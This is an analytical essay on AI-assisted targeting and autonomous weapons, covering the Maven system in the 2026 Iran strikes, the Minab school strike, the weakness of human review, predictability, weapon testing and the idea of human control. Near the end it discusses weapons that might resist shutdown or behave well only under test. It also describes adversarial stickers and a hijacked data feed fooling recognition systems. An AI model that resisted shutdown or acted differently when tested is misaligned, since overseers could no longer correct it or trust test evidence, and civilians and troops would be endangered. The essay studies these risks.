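The United States and Israel began large-scale strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and that the total had reached 13,000 after a month. Maven is American military software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, a 20-person American unit using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

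A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer, because many people can work at once and planners may have prepared much of the list in advance. Reviewing each target for an hour would have required about 42 people working at all times. But Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told Newsweek that the time operators have to review the collected intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

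On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. By late November the Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry. O'Connor cites media reports, sourced to American officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record.

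Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both could be true, which would show that a final human decision guarantees little. A reviewer who checked the recommendation against the same outdated record would have found no discrepancy. Only a source independent of that record, such as recent imagery, could have revealed the school. It is unclear whether the reviewers had such imagery or the time to look at it.

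Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, said that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies current military practice can speed up such errors. On that view, Minab was an old kind of mistake that the software mainly sped up. So far, little evidence suggests that such software makes strikes safer. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

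### Training, design and delay

Training has the most encouraging results. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, which made little difference to the civilians. But Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training was responsible. West Point selects its students, and the cadets already knew more about AI and were better at the practice task. Statistical adjustment for these differences helps, but participants were not randomly assigned to West Point.

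In the larger survey, people with moderate familiarity deferred to the algorithm most. A short introductory course might therefore do harm by moving an operator from distrust to overconfidence. This too is only a correlation, and a course that showed operators the system's actual failures might have a different effect.

The evidence on interface design comes mainly from outside the armed forces. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A line of text saying why the software chose a building may therefore make a reviewer more confident without improving the decision. A more promising design would show the imagery and ask for the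 reviewer's judgement before revealing the recommendation, as the aircraft experiments did. This would take longer, and the experiments did not compare it with showing the recommendation first.

Designers could also enforce a delay. The ICRC suggests building in an alert and enough time for a person to intervene or authorize before the system attacks, but it doesn't measure how many errors this would prevent. The aircraft experiments can't isolate the effect of time, because their harder rounds combined shorter time limits with more heavily obscured images. A minimum review time would at least prevent reflexive approval, but a reviewer with no new information to examine will not use the extra time well.

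After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A second program could catch the first one's errors if it draws on different data. If both use the same records, matching outputs add little evidence that they are correct, and a reviewer may find them even harder to question than a single output.

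These remedies are of little use unless armies find out whether they work. Lewis argues that the biggest risk is that militaries won't assess the effects of their strikes, and so won't be able to tell whether their tools are helping. Armies could also test reviewers by slipping false recommendations into exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airport security similarly tests screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

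### Bad review and remote control

The evidence does not support the general conclusion that a remote operator's approval is a formality and that armies should rely on testing the weapon instead. Most of it concerns people who approve or reject suggestions from others, sometimes in great numbers and with little information of their own. A drone crew who have watched a building for hours and found the target themselves are better placed to judge, though they too can misread what they see. Lavender and Maven are not robots, and the same weak review could precede a strike by a crewed aircraft.

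Even poor review usually catches something. In the first calculation, removing the reviewers would raise wrong strikes from seven to ten. Removing them would be an improvement only if their presence did harm in some other way, which is possible. Commanders may accept less accurate software because a person checks it, or approve more strikes than they otherwise would. Reviewers may also be blamed for errors that nobody could have caught in 20 seconds.

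A more serious practical objection is that good review needs time, independent information and a manageable number of targets, while armies adopt targeting software largely to strike more targets faster. If they always choose speed, bad versions of remote control will be the norm, and it will not help much that better versions are possible. But with most buildings and many vehicles, an army can choose to work more slowly. It can limit the number of recommendations to what its reviewers can properly examine, and accept that it will attack fewer targets.

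Weak review therefore shows that a person's approval is not enough for control, but it does not rule out remote control. A government that relies on remote control should be able to show how often its operators reject wrong targets under realistic conditions, just as it would have to show how well an autonomous weapon recognizes them. The ship's gun remains an exception because its crew have no time to review targets and must rely on what they already know about its behaviour when they switch it on.

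## What predictability means and how it can be shown

People who argue about autonomous weapons often use "predictability" for several different kinds of knowledge. The crew of a ship's automatic gun, for example, may know that it seldom jams, that it behaves as it did in trials, what it is likely to fire at in the next ten minutes, or why its computer treats one radar echo as a missile and another as a seagull. They can know one of these things without knowing the others.

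### Four kinds of confidence in a weapon

Reliability is how often a system performs as intended. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, notes that reliability has been a traditional standard for judging weapons. One failure of reliability occurred in October 2007, when a robotic gun in South Africa malfunctioned and fired 500 explosive rounds, killing nine soldiers and seriously injuring fourteen, according to Royakkers and Olsthoorn. But a weapon can also kill the wrong people while working as its makers intended.

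The ICRC's 2019 paper separates reliability from predictability, which it uses in two senses. In the narrow sense, predictability means knowing the process by which a system carries out its task. In the broad sense, it means knowing what will result from using the system in a particular situation. A landmine can be highly reliable and highly predictable in the narrow sense, but it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense because anyone may step on it. The ICRC says much the same of a loitering munition that homes in on radars.

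The narrow sense covers two things that machine learning has pulled apart. A neural network, which learns from examples and does not follow rules that a programmer wrote, may treat new images just as it treated the test images, although nobody can say how it reaches its answers. UNIDIR's main study of such "black box" systems, Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, treats these as separate requirements: an AI system should do what people expect, and it should do so for reasons they can understand. That gives four qualities in all, and a weapon can have any one of them without the other three:

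| Quality | Meaning | A weapon with only this quality |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It almost always performs as intended | A munition that keeps learning after launch hits only enemy radars, but with tactics that never appeared in tests and that nobody foresaw or can explain |
| Technical predictability | It performs as it did in tests | A munition with opaque software misses 40% of its targets, just as in tests, and nobody knows which vehicle it will attack next |
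| Operational predictability | Its users can foresee the particular attack | A faulty munition with opaque software, performing worse than in tests, searches an islet where the only object is an enemy radar vehicle |
| Understandability | People can explain why it acts as it does | A corroded landmine often fails and no longer needs the weight it needed in tests. Its mechanism is simple, but nobody knows who will step on it |

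The users of the munition over the islet can't be sure that it will strike, but they know what it would hit, and this knowledge comes from the islet rather than the weapon. A manufacturer therefore can't build in operational predictability and certify it once. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) similarly conclude in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that predictability and understandability are not fixed or universally measurable, because they depend on the surroundings and on how well the users understand the system.

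The law of war depends most on operational predictability, and the other three qualities matter largely because they support the commander's judgement before launch. Article 36 argues that a system is not predictable to users who do not understand it well enough. Someone who knows that a landmine responds to weight can work out that a cow will set it off, without testing it on cows, but nobody can reason this way about a black box. *AI, the Box, and the Black*, a June 2026 article from the Lieber Institute, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Tests could show that the process tells targets from other objects, but only in conditions like those tested.

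Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, endorses a less demanding standard proposed by the legal scholar Alan Schuller. Users would not have to foresee the particular attack, as long as it was reasonably predictable that the weapon would comply with IHL. A commander could be confident that every target would be lawful without knowing which ones the weapon would choose. But proportionality depends on the target's surroundings, so a commander who can't foresee where the strikes will fall can't be confident that they will comply, unless almost any strike on such a target in the area would be acceptable. In practice, Schuller's standard also seems to require strict limits on where the weapon operates.

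### How limits make the same weapon more predictable

A machine's predictability depends on its surroundings as well as its design. According to the ICRC, engineers find it much easier to make an aircraft's autopilot predictable than a self-driving car, partly because the aircraft's surroundings are simpler. According to *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, users can improve predictability by controlling the context of use, understanding the weapon and understanding the environment.

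Suppose a munition searches for a type of military truck and has a 1% probability of mistaking any given civilian object for one. In an area with 20 civilian objects, the chance of at least one error is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). In an area with 100, the chance is about 63%, so the same munition's effects are less predictable there.

Each of the usual limits changes one of these numbers. If civilian objects are evenly spread, doubling the radius of the search area raises their number from 20 to 80 and the chance of an error from 18% to 55%. A longer search has a similar effect. On a road with ten civilian vehicles an hour, the munition would encounter 20 in two hours and 100 in ten.

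Limiting the type of target can reduce the 1% probability of error per object. If the munition attacked only objects that few civilian objects resemble, such as air-defence radars, that probability might fall to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one error among 100 objects to about 10%. Requiring a closer match with the target profile could have the same effect. But the ICRC notes that software tuned to raise fewer false alarms may also miss more of the objects it should find.

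A limit on the number of attacks rules out a series of errors but leaves a considerable chance of one. With 100 civilian objects in the area, the munition has about a 26% chance of mistaking two or more of them for its target, but it cannot strike two if it is limited to one attack.

These calculations assume that mistakes are independent, which is often wrong. If the 20 objects were buses of the same model, the munition might misidentify all of them or none. The chance of any error would then be only 1%, but an error could mean attacks on all 20. A limit on the number of attacks is especially valuable against this kind of failure, which an average error rate does not reveal.

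With 1,000 independent objects, at least one error would be practically certain, although nobody could say which object the munition would hit. UNIDIR (2021) calls such failures "known unknowns", because they are inevitable but cannot be anticipated individually. Spazian and colleagues see a paradox for responsibility, since it may be unfair to blame people for a fault they could not specifically foresee, yet those people knew that all autonomous systems sometimes fail. At least in a case like this one, the calculation supports holding the commander responsible. A commander who knows the error rate and roughly how many civilian objects are in the area can see that the munition should not be launched there, even without knowing which object it would hit.

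Armies already use weapons that choose targets within such limits. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) mentions long-range anti-ship missiles that can pick out particular vessels from a group, using parameters that designers or operators set in advance.

### Forbidding the weapon to learn after launch

Limits on where and when a weapon operates are less useful if the weapon changes. Most civilian machine-learning systems stop learning before deployment, and the ICRC reports that systems that keep learning during use make more errors and fail more often. Its example is a chatbot that kept learning from conversations and soon expressed extremist views.

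Reinforcement learning, in which software learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, can produce particularly strange results. Researchers gave a simulated six-legged robot the goal of walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. It learned to flip over and walk on its elbows. A rule against learning after launch would give testers a chance to find such surprises before launch, though it would not prevent them from arising during development.

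The rule also has a drawback. Hua argues that a machine that learns "on the job" can adapt far better to uncertain surroundings. A weapon that can't learn may become outdated as the war changes. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give new military uniforms as an example of a change that could make combatants harder to classify. An army could retrain and retest the software between missions, which is slower but ensures that the weapon it launches is the same as the one it tested.

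Schulzke, whom Royakkers and Olsthoorn quote, argues that even if a weapon could learn, its original programming would still constrain its actions. If learning could not alter the boundaries of the weapon's search area or when it shuts down, its users would keep some operational predictability. They would know where and when it might attack, but much less about what it might attack.

### What a run of successful tests proves

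Testing can support the 1% error rate used in the example. Suppose testers present the munition with 300 civilian objects, one after another, and it attacks none of them. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The confidence level describes the test, which a weapon with an error rate of 1% or more would pass less than one time in twenty.

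As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without an error, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by *n*. Supporting an error rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without an error, and supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one error occurs, supporting a rate below 1% takes about 470 trials.

After 300 trials without an error, the munition could still have an error rate of nearly 1%, which would mean a chance of about 63% of at least one error among 100 civilian objects. To keep that chance below 5%, an army would need an error rate of about 0.05% per object, and it would take about 5,800 trials without an error to support that figure. For 20 objects, about 1,200 would be enough. The number of trials needed rises in proportion to the number of civilian objects the weapon will meet, so a tighter limit on area or time also greatly reduces the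 testing needed.

An army cannot calculate whether 5% is low enough. The ICRC raises the same difficulty with self-driving cars, whose software may label an object "94% pedestrian". It asks what this means for predictability, and whether the figure would have to be 99.9%. The label is the software's own estimate, and is informative only if about 94 of every 100 objects given that label are pedestrians, which also has to be tested.

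The trials must be independent as well as numerous. Three hundred pictures of one bus, taken a second apart, amount to little more than one trial. Live trials with hundreds of different objects are slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on simulation, which can produce thousands of cases overnight. But the ICRC warns that simulations generally can't replicate the real world, even for simple tasks, and that designers can only include the critical situations they know about. Developers therefore still have to show that the simulation is accurate before they can use its results to predict how the weapon will behave in the real world.

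### When the battlefield differs from the test

Good test results alone do not justify a claim about how a weapon will behave in the field. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe three parts of an assurance case: a claim about the system, evidence for it, and an argument that evidence from the test conditions supports the claim about real use. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices for their suitability to AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals over many steps, use tools and may keep a memory. They concluded that the argument is the weak part, so a developer can complete every required test and still have little basis for saying how the system will behave in service.

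The argument can fail even for software that only has to identify the vehicle in a picture. Colijn and Podar describe a common practice in which developers collect one dataset and randomly split it into training and test sets. The test pictures then come from the same places and sensors as the training pictures, so high accuracy shows only that the software can handle similar pictures.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) examined what such scores measure in radar images, which a weapon could use at night or through cloud. The best-known collection of these images shows ten types of military vehicle, and a modern neural network identified 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then trained and tested the network on the same images with the vehicle blacked out, leaving only a thin frame of background. It still chose the right vehicle 73.3% of the time,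 compared with 10% for guessing. The backgrounds differed between vehicle types, and the network had learned those differences.

A newer collection covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of scene. When Shaya trained the network on simple scenes, it was 96.8% accurate on other images of those scenes and 22.8% accurate on images of factories, towns and woodland. Showing it only the vehicle raised its accuracy in these new scenes to just 30.8%, so the background caused only some of the errors. A model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better in the new scenes, and relied on the background even more when the scenes were familiar.

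Accuracy also depended on the angle from which the radar looked down. At the angles used in training, average accuracy was 83 to 89%. With the amount of training data held constant, it was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Shaya also found that adding training images from a missing angle for only some vehicle types can reduce accuracy on the others. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network was correct 22.4% of the time when it had no training images from the test angle for any type. When it had them for most types, its accuracy on the few remaining types fell to 9.0%, because it misclassified most of those vehicles as types it had been trained on from that angle. If an army had images of enemy vehicles from every angle but of local vans from only a few, the same effect could cause vans to be classified as targets.

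The important result is the size of the drop, from 96.8% to 22.8%. The first figure gave no reason to expect the second, and more test images from the same scenes would not have revealed the problem. Neither figure gives the error rate of any weapon, because the network had to choose among dozens of vehicle types, whereas a munition may only need to separate one type from everything else and can hold fire when the match is poor.

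*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detection models on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The team included researchers from European defence companies. The footage was new and private, so no model could have been trained on it. The models only had to detect people and vehicles, without distinguishing a tank from a car. The best model approached an average precision of 30%, a score that reflects both how many objects it found and how many of its detections were correct. All the models performed poorly on small objects filmed from the air, which is how most targets first appear on a drone's camera.

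Additional training on civilian drone footage improved the results from the air but worsened them from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. An army that trained its software on such images would presumably get much better results, so their experiment is mainly a warning against using civilian software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) likewise cautions that weapons using models from civilian settings may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) also warns that poor, scarce or biased data may lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes.

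### Deliberate deception

Ordinary trials measure how often a weapon makes mistakes with the objects it happens to meet, but an enemy can choose which objects it meets. If the weapon mistakes one kind of object in a hundred for its target, an enemy who discovers which kind can cause the error at will, so the error rate in combat may be much higher than 1%.

In one experiment, researchers placed small stickers on a stop sign and made an image-recognition system for cars classify it as a speed limit sign. Such tricks can be hard to use because, as the ICRC notes, they have to keep working as the camera moves, and an image that fools one algorithm may not fool another. But the ICRC expects that an enemy in war would constantly try to deceive these systems, unlike most people on a city street.

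Devitt explains why a good record gives less assurance than it seems to. A soldier in a tank is about to fire at a building and checks a data feed that has always been accurate. The enemy has secretly taken over the feed and inserted a made-up report of civilians in front of the building. By coincidence, some civilians are walking past. The soldier's belief is true, and the feed's record seems to justify it, but the soldier does not know that civilians are there, because the feed would have reported them whether or not they were. A weapon that relied on the same feed could pass every test and later be right only by luck.

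One defence is to require several independent sources to agree. Devitt imagines a drone that normally identifies targets with its own software, a human operator and separate intelligence. If jamming leaves it with only its own software, it may have to abandon the mission. The requirement makes the drone more predictable but gives the enemy an easy way to make it turn back. An army under pressure would be tempted to remove the safeguard.

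### Updates, memory and other machines

Software updates can invalidate test results too. Three thousand error-free trials are evidence about the version tested. Repeating the full series for monthly updates would take 36,000 trials a year. Testers would more likely repeat a small part and argue that the update had not affected the rest. Engineers can often trace what a change to conventional software affects, but retraining a neural network may alter its response to any image, which makes that argument much harder to support.

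Some systems change even if nobody updates them. Richard and colleagues point out that an AI agent with a memory changes from one week to the next. It may also choose new sources of information or tools that testers never examined. Their study does not cover simple rule-based systems, and its concerns hardly apply to a ship's gun with fixed software, but they would apply to a future weapon that used an AI agent to plan its own search.

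Testing machines separately does not show how they will behave together. Ten drones that respond to one another form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger groups. Suppose each drone attacks hot vehicles and has passed its own tests. Without any drone malfunctioning, the first could destroy a truck, the burning wreck could attract the second, and the third could strike an ambulance that has stopped beside the fire with its engine running. Spazian and colleagues warn of such hidden interactions and feedback loops, and think they may be more likely in systems that rely on machine learning.

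An army can test its own drones as a group, but it can't include the enemy's machines in those tests, so it will probably see some interactions between the two sides' machines for the first time in battle.

Colijn and Podar also warn of weapons that resist being shut down, or that behave well only while being tested. Their examples are invented, and a munition that only matches images to a target profile has no obvious way to do either. Good behavior only during tests would be especially serious in a weapon controlled by a more general AI system. If the system could tell a test from a real attack, thousands of successful trials might provide no evidence of how it would behave in the attack.

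Richard and colleagues think test evidence can still support narrower claims, provided that testing methods mature. Such claims would apply to a defined type of mission, with constraints that the system enforces as it runs and measured variation between runs. The evidence would expire under stated conditions, and someone would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

Testers might claim that the munition in the example has an error rate below 0.1%, but only for one software version, in open farmland in summer, from certain angles, and until the enemy changes its vehicles or begins to use decoys. This is a modest claim, but a commander could check most of its conditions before launch. Whether such predictability amounts to control is a separate question.

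### What an AI developer says about its own models

In February 2026 Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, publicly judged its technology unready for autonomous weapons. It was already supplying its Claude models to the US Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. The department wanted AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies but would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

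On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026). He did not oppose such weapons in principle and said they might prove critical for national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. In a later statement, Anthropic repeated that using current models in this way would endanger American troops and civilians.

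The judgement deserves some weight because Anthropic knows its models well and had a commercial reason to say the opposite. Amodei wrote that the department had threatened to remove the company from its systems, label it a "supply chain risk" and use emergency powers to force it to drop the restrictions. But he gave no error rate, described no tests and did not say how reliable a model would have to be. He also raised a separate objection, that fully autonomous weapons without proper oversight can't be relied on to exercise the judgement of trained troops. More successful trials at recognizing vehicles would not answer this objection.

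Amodei was writing about the general-purpose models of early 2026. His statement matters most for plans to give a general-purpose model the whole task of finding and attacking targets. It does not show that a ship's gun with fixed rules or a munition that recognizes one type of radar is unreliable.

The department continued to bring AI agents into military work in June 2026, when it launched Agent Network. The system is meant to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options, and the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues cite this promise in their review and find that the documented testing methods do not yet support broad claims about how such systems will behave.

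## Whether a predictable weapon is a controlled one

Suppose that testers have established how a munition behaves over open farmland in summer, and a commander who understands their results launches it there in summer. Nobody watches it afterwards. There is a serious argument that the commander still controls it:

1. To control an act is to be able to bring about the effects one intends and avoid others.
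2. A person who launches a weapon whose behaviour they understand well has that ability.
3. The person does not need to decide anything later.
4. Such a weapon is therefore under human control.

If the argument works, remote operation is only one way to control a weapon, and a well-understood weapon can do without it.

### Missiles and software

The most familiar support for the argument comes from missiles. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that military leaders have little or no ability to change what a cruise missile hits once it is in the air. A missile that flies 800 kilometres at 800 km/h arrives an hour after launch, yet few people would say its commander has lost control of it. A ballistic missile is an even clearer case. Wallach told the UN's experts in April 2016 that nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable.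 A ballistic missile comes closer to that than most weapons because it mostly coasts under gravity once its engine stops.

Wallach favours a ban on autonomous weapons but raises the comparison with cruise missiles as an obstacle to one. In Wallach's example, an army loads a walking robot with explosives and sends it to the coordinates of a military outpost. While the robot is on its way, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital for injured civilians. Under a strict requirement of human control, someone would have to inspect the site just before the explosion. Cruise missiles would fail that requirement too, so anyone who denies that the robot is under control has to explain why the missile is. Governments will not accept a definition of autonomous weapons that covers weapons they already rely on.

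Tim McFarland defends the argument's conclusion in *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, whose contributors do not speak for the ICRC. McFarland points out that the computer in an autonomous weapon runs software that people wrote, and that even a weapon that learns does so by a method people gave it. The choice is therefore between a human decision made "live" during the attack and a decision process that people specified earlier.

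A computer worm that spreads much further than its author meant is still following its author's instructions, so writing a weapon's instructions can't be enough to control it. McFarland has a better argument, which defines meaningful control by its purpose: taking whatever measures, human or technical, will ensure that an operation fulfils the commander's intent and respects the law. Sometimes that requires an operator, and sometimes software can do it. Armies may rely on the software only as far as they can show that it meets both requirements, so this version of the argument depends on evidence from testing.

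### Schuller's test of reasonable predictability

Schuller, a US Marine Corps officer and legal scholar, turned a similar idea into a test of whether a weapon's compliance with IHL is reasonably predictable. According to Hua, if a weapon passes, programming alone can provide the control, and nobody has to approve an attack shortly beforehand. People need to predict only the behaviour that matters to the law. If they can't, the weapon may be "unlawfully autonomous". Schuller chose "reasonable" because near-certainty is impossible in war, and a standard lower than "reasonable" would encourage operators to blame the computer.

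The test rules out some things that engineers can automate. Schuller argues in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* that people may never "functionally" delegate the decision to kill. They would do so by giving a machine so much freedom that they no longer reasonably control that decision. Whether they keep control depends on the machine's physical capabilities, such as range and weapons, combined with the authority its software gives it.

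Schuller imagines two weapons. One is an uncrewed submarine that hunts enemy submarines. It uses intercepted signals, sounds and movements to calculate how certain it is, as a percentage, that an object is an enemy submarine, and attacks if that percentage exceeds a cut-off set by people. Fixed rules can stop it from attacking in a harbour or near an unidentified vessel. Few civilians travel at that depth, so even a mistaken attack is unlikely to kill any.

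The other is "Surrender Bot", which enters buildings with a powerful laser and learns during combat how best to make enemy soldiers surrender. It never attacks anyone who has surrendered or is already wounded, but it sometimes injures a soldier deliberately so that the screams will persuade the others. Its users get the result they wanted, but by a method none of them chose. Schuller argues that engineers can express in numbers whether something is a submarine, but not the ban on causing unnecessary suffering. They would have to forbid every cruel method in advance, including those nobody has thought of.

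Surrender Bot shows how much the argument's opening premise requires. Producing the intended effect is often easier than avoiding all the others, because someone has to know what those others are. Schuller also admits a drawback to solving this with strict rules. If programmers allowed the robot only to kill instantly or wait, it would be highly predictable but not much more useful than older weapons.

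Schuller gives no figure for what is reasonable, and a single figure would probably be a mistake. Wallach notes that analysts often calculate risk by multiplying the probability of an event by its consequences. By that measure, a weapon with a 1% chance of wrongly killing ten people causes 0.1 expected deaths, while one with a 0.1% chance of wrongly killing 10,000 causes ten, even though it is ten times less likely to go wrong. Wallach would therefore prohibit autonomous systems that can launch nuclear weapons, however rarely they fail.

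### Weapons as engineered products

The argument from predictability also leaves open who has to understand the weapon. The philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015) suggest an answer in *Just War and Robots' Killings* by comparing weapons with bridges. No bridge is perfectly safe, so society sets a "tolerance level", the reliability a bridge must have under stated conditions. It might have to last 100 years at temperatures from −20 to 50°C, carrying vehicles of up to 5 tons. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses after rain that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because the money needed to make it withstand such rain could have done more good elsewhere.

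The tolerance level for an autonomous weapon would be how reliably it must attack only combatants. Public authorities would set the level, test the weapon and license it. Engineers would have to build the weapon to that standard, and commanders would have to use it only in the conditions the standard covers. Each group would be to blame for deaths caused by its own failure.

Some deaths would remain even if everyone did their part. Simpson and Müller consider a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and argue that these deaths could be tragic without being anyone's fault. For that to be so, the weapon must expose the enemy country's civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. They compare the weapon to a dam above a valley. The dam might break, which is a new danger for the villagers, but they are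 better off if their overall risk of drowning falls.

This argument holds that such weapons can be permissible, but it does not quite show that anyone controls them. It does make the second premise more realistic, because a commander could know how a weapon behaves by trusting a stated limit, as a driver trusts the posted weight limit on a bridge. However, knowledge and responsibility may then end up with different people, which is how tracing failed in the earlier example of the programmers and the untrained commanders.

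War also makes inspection harder. Unlike a bridge inspector, who usually works for the public that will cross the bridge, the authority that licenses a weapon works for the country that hopes to win with it. Simpson and Müller recognize that the people at risk have not consented, and they want international organizations to hold governments to account. But an army at war seems unlikely to show outsiders its targeting software.

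### Choosing a target and choosing a class

The missile comparison leaves out who selects the target. A person chooses the building that a cruise missile will hit, but when a munition searches for its own target, people choose only a class of objects and the munition selects one of them. Its users may fully understand the rule it follows and still not know where it will strike. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* goes further, saying that such systems will decide where and when to attack and that even the most advanced computer scientists can't foresee those decisions. That is too strong for a munition with a fixed target profile, a boundary and a time limit, though it may be fair for a weapon that plans its own operations.

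Defenders can reply that all attacks involve uncertainty, even those with a person at the controls. In another ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons*, Merel Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot enters the coordinates, flies to within range and releases the bombs when the aircraft's computer suggests it. Satellite signals then guide them. The pilot never sees the compound and makes no legal assessment. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread across the whole organization and that it is a mistake to look for it in the last person to press a button.

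The F-16 example undermines the idea that control requires an operator who watches the target, but it gives much less support to the idea that weapons that choose their own targets are under human control. In the F-16 case, somebody had studied the compound and estimated who might be hurt nearby. Nobody has done that for the target of a searching munition, because nobody knows which object it will strike.

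Artillery looks like a better comparison. Gunners know roughly how far their shells will scatter but not which person a fragment will hit. But if most of the shells land within 50 metres of the aiming point, the gunners can ask what lies inside that circle. A munition that searches within five kilometres covers an area 10,000 times as large. This difference is one of degree, and it disappears if the search area is small enough. For example, a commander who sends a munition into a walled depot that contains only tanks knows about as much as the gunners do.

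### A known error rate and an unknown victim

A commander can know a weapon's error rate accurately without knowing who will die. If a weapon attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, an army that uses it against 1,000 combatants should expect to attack about ten non-combatants. The commander can raise or lower this number by using the weapon more or less, but can't spare any particular one of the ten. Similarly, a transport minister who raises a speed limit may know roughly how many more people will die, but people wouldn't usually say that the minister controls the crashes.

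So the second premise conflates control over a rate with control over an attack. Knowing the rate helps a government decide whether to buy the weapon, but the legality of each attack depends on the harm expected from it.

A rate is also hard to enforce afterwards. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient does not show whether the drug meets that standard, because the answer depends on everyone else who took it. Similarly, suppose a weapon attacks 200 combatants and three non-combatants when the permitted rate implies two. A weapon that met the standard exactly would do that badly or worse about a third of the time, so its makers could plausibly blame bad luck, and the families of the three could not prove otherwise.

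Not knowing who will die raises a further difficulty for Simpson and Müller, who do not think a lower total of deaths is enough. They consider a population of 20 million in which 40 people would otherwise be expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 but multiplies the risk to one million people by five. They find the second policy objectionable unless there is some other reason for it, because it endangers some people for the benefit of others. They think autonomous weapons can avoid this objection, since the enemy's civilians would also be safer.

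But a weapon's errors fall disproportionately on civilians who resemble the target profile. If 100,000 civilians each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of being killed by a human army, the expected number of deaths is 100. If autonomous weapons lower the risk to 1 in 2,000 for most of them but raise it to 1 in 100 for the 1,000 who drive vans that look like military trucks, expected deaths fall to about 60, but the drivers are in ten times as much danger. Simpson and Müller reject this kind of policy, so their condition should apply separately to each group that the weapon might endanger. That would make it harder to meet and much harder to test.

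### What can change after launch

Wallach's example of the outpost contradicts the premise that no later decision is needed. The robot worked perfectly, and its commander knew exactly where it would explode, but did not know that the outpost would be a hospital by then. Comparing the robot to a missile does not help, because a missile would have hit the hospital too. Perhaps people control a missile only as long as the reasons for launching it still hold, and armies accept a risk on long flights that they would rather avoid.

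The obvious reply is to keep missions short and narrow, so that there is little time for anything to change. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, accordingly makes time and geography two of the three factors in a test of human control. (The third is discernment.) A rough calculation shows how much time matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any hour that something happens which would make the attack wrong, such as civilians moving in beside the target:

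| Time between the last human decision and the strike | Chance that the attack has become wrong |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.08% |
| 1 hour | 1% |
| 9 hours | 9% |
| 1 day | 21% |
| 30 days | over 99.9% |

The 1% figure is invented, and a real rate would not be constant. A market square, for example, may be empty all night and fill within half an hour in the morning. The reply is still sound for missions that last only minutes in quiet places, but it weakens steadily as missions get longer.

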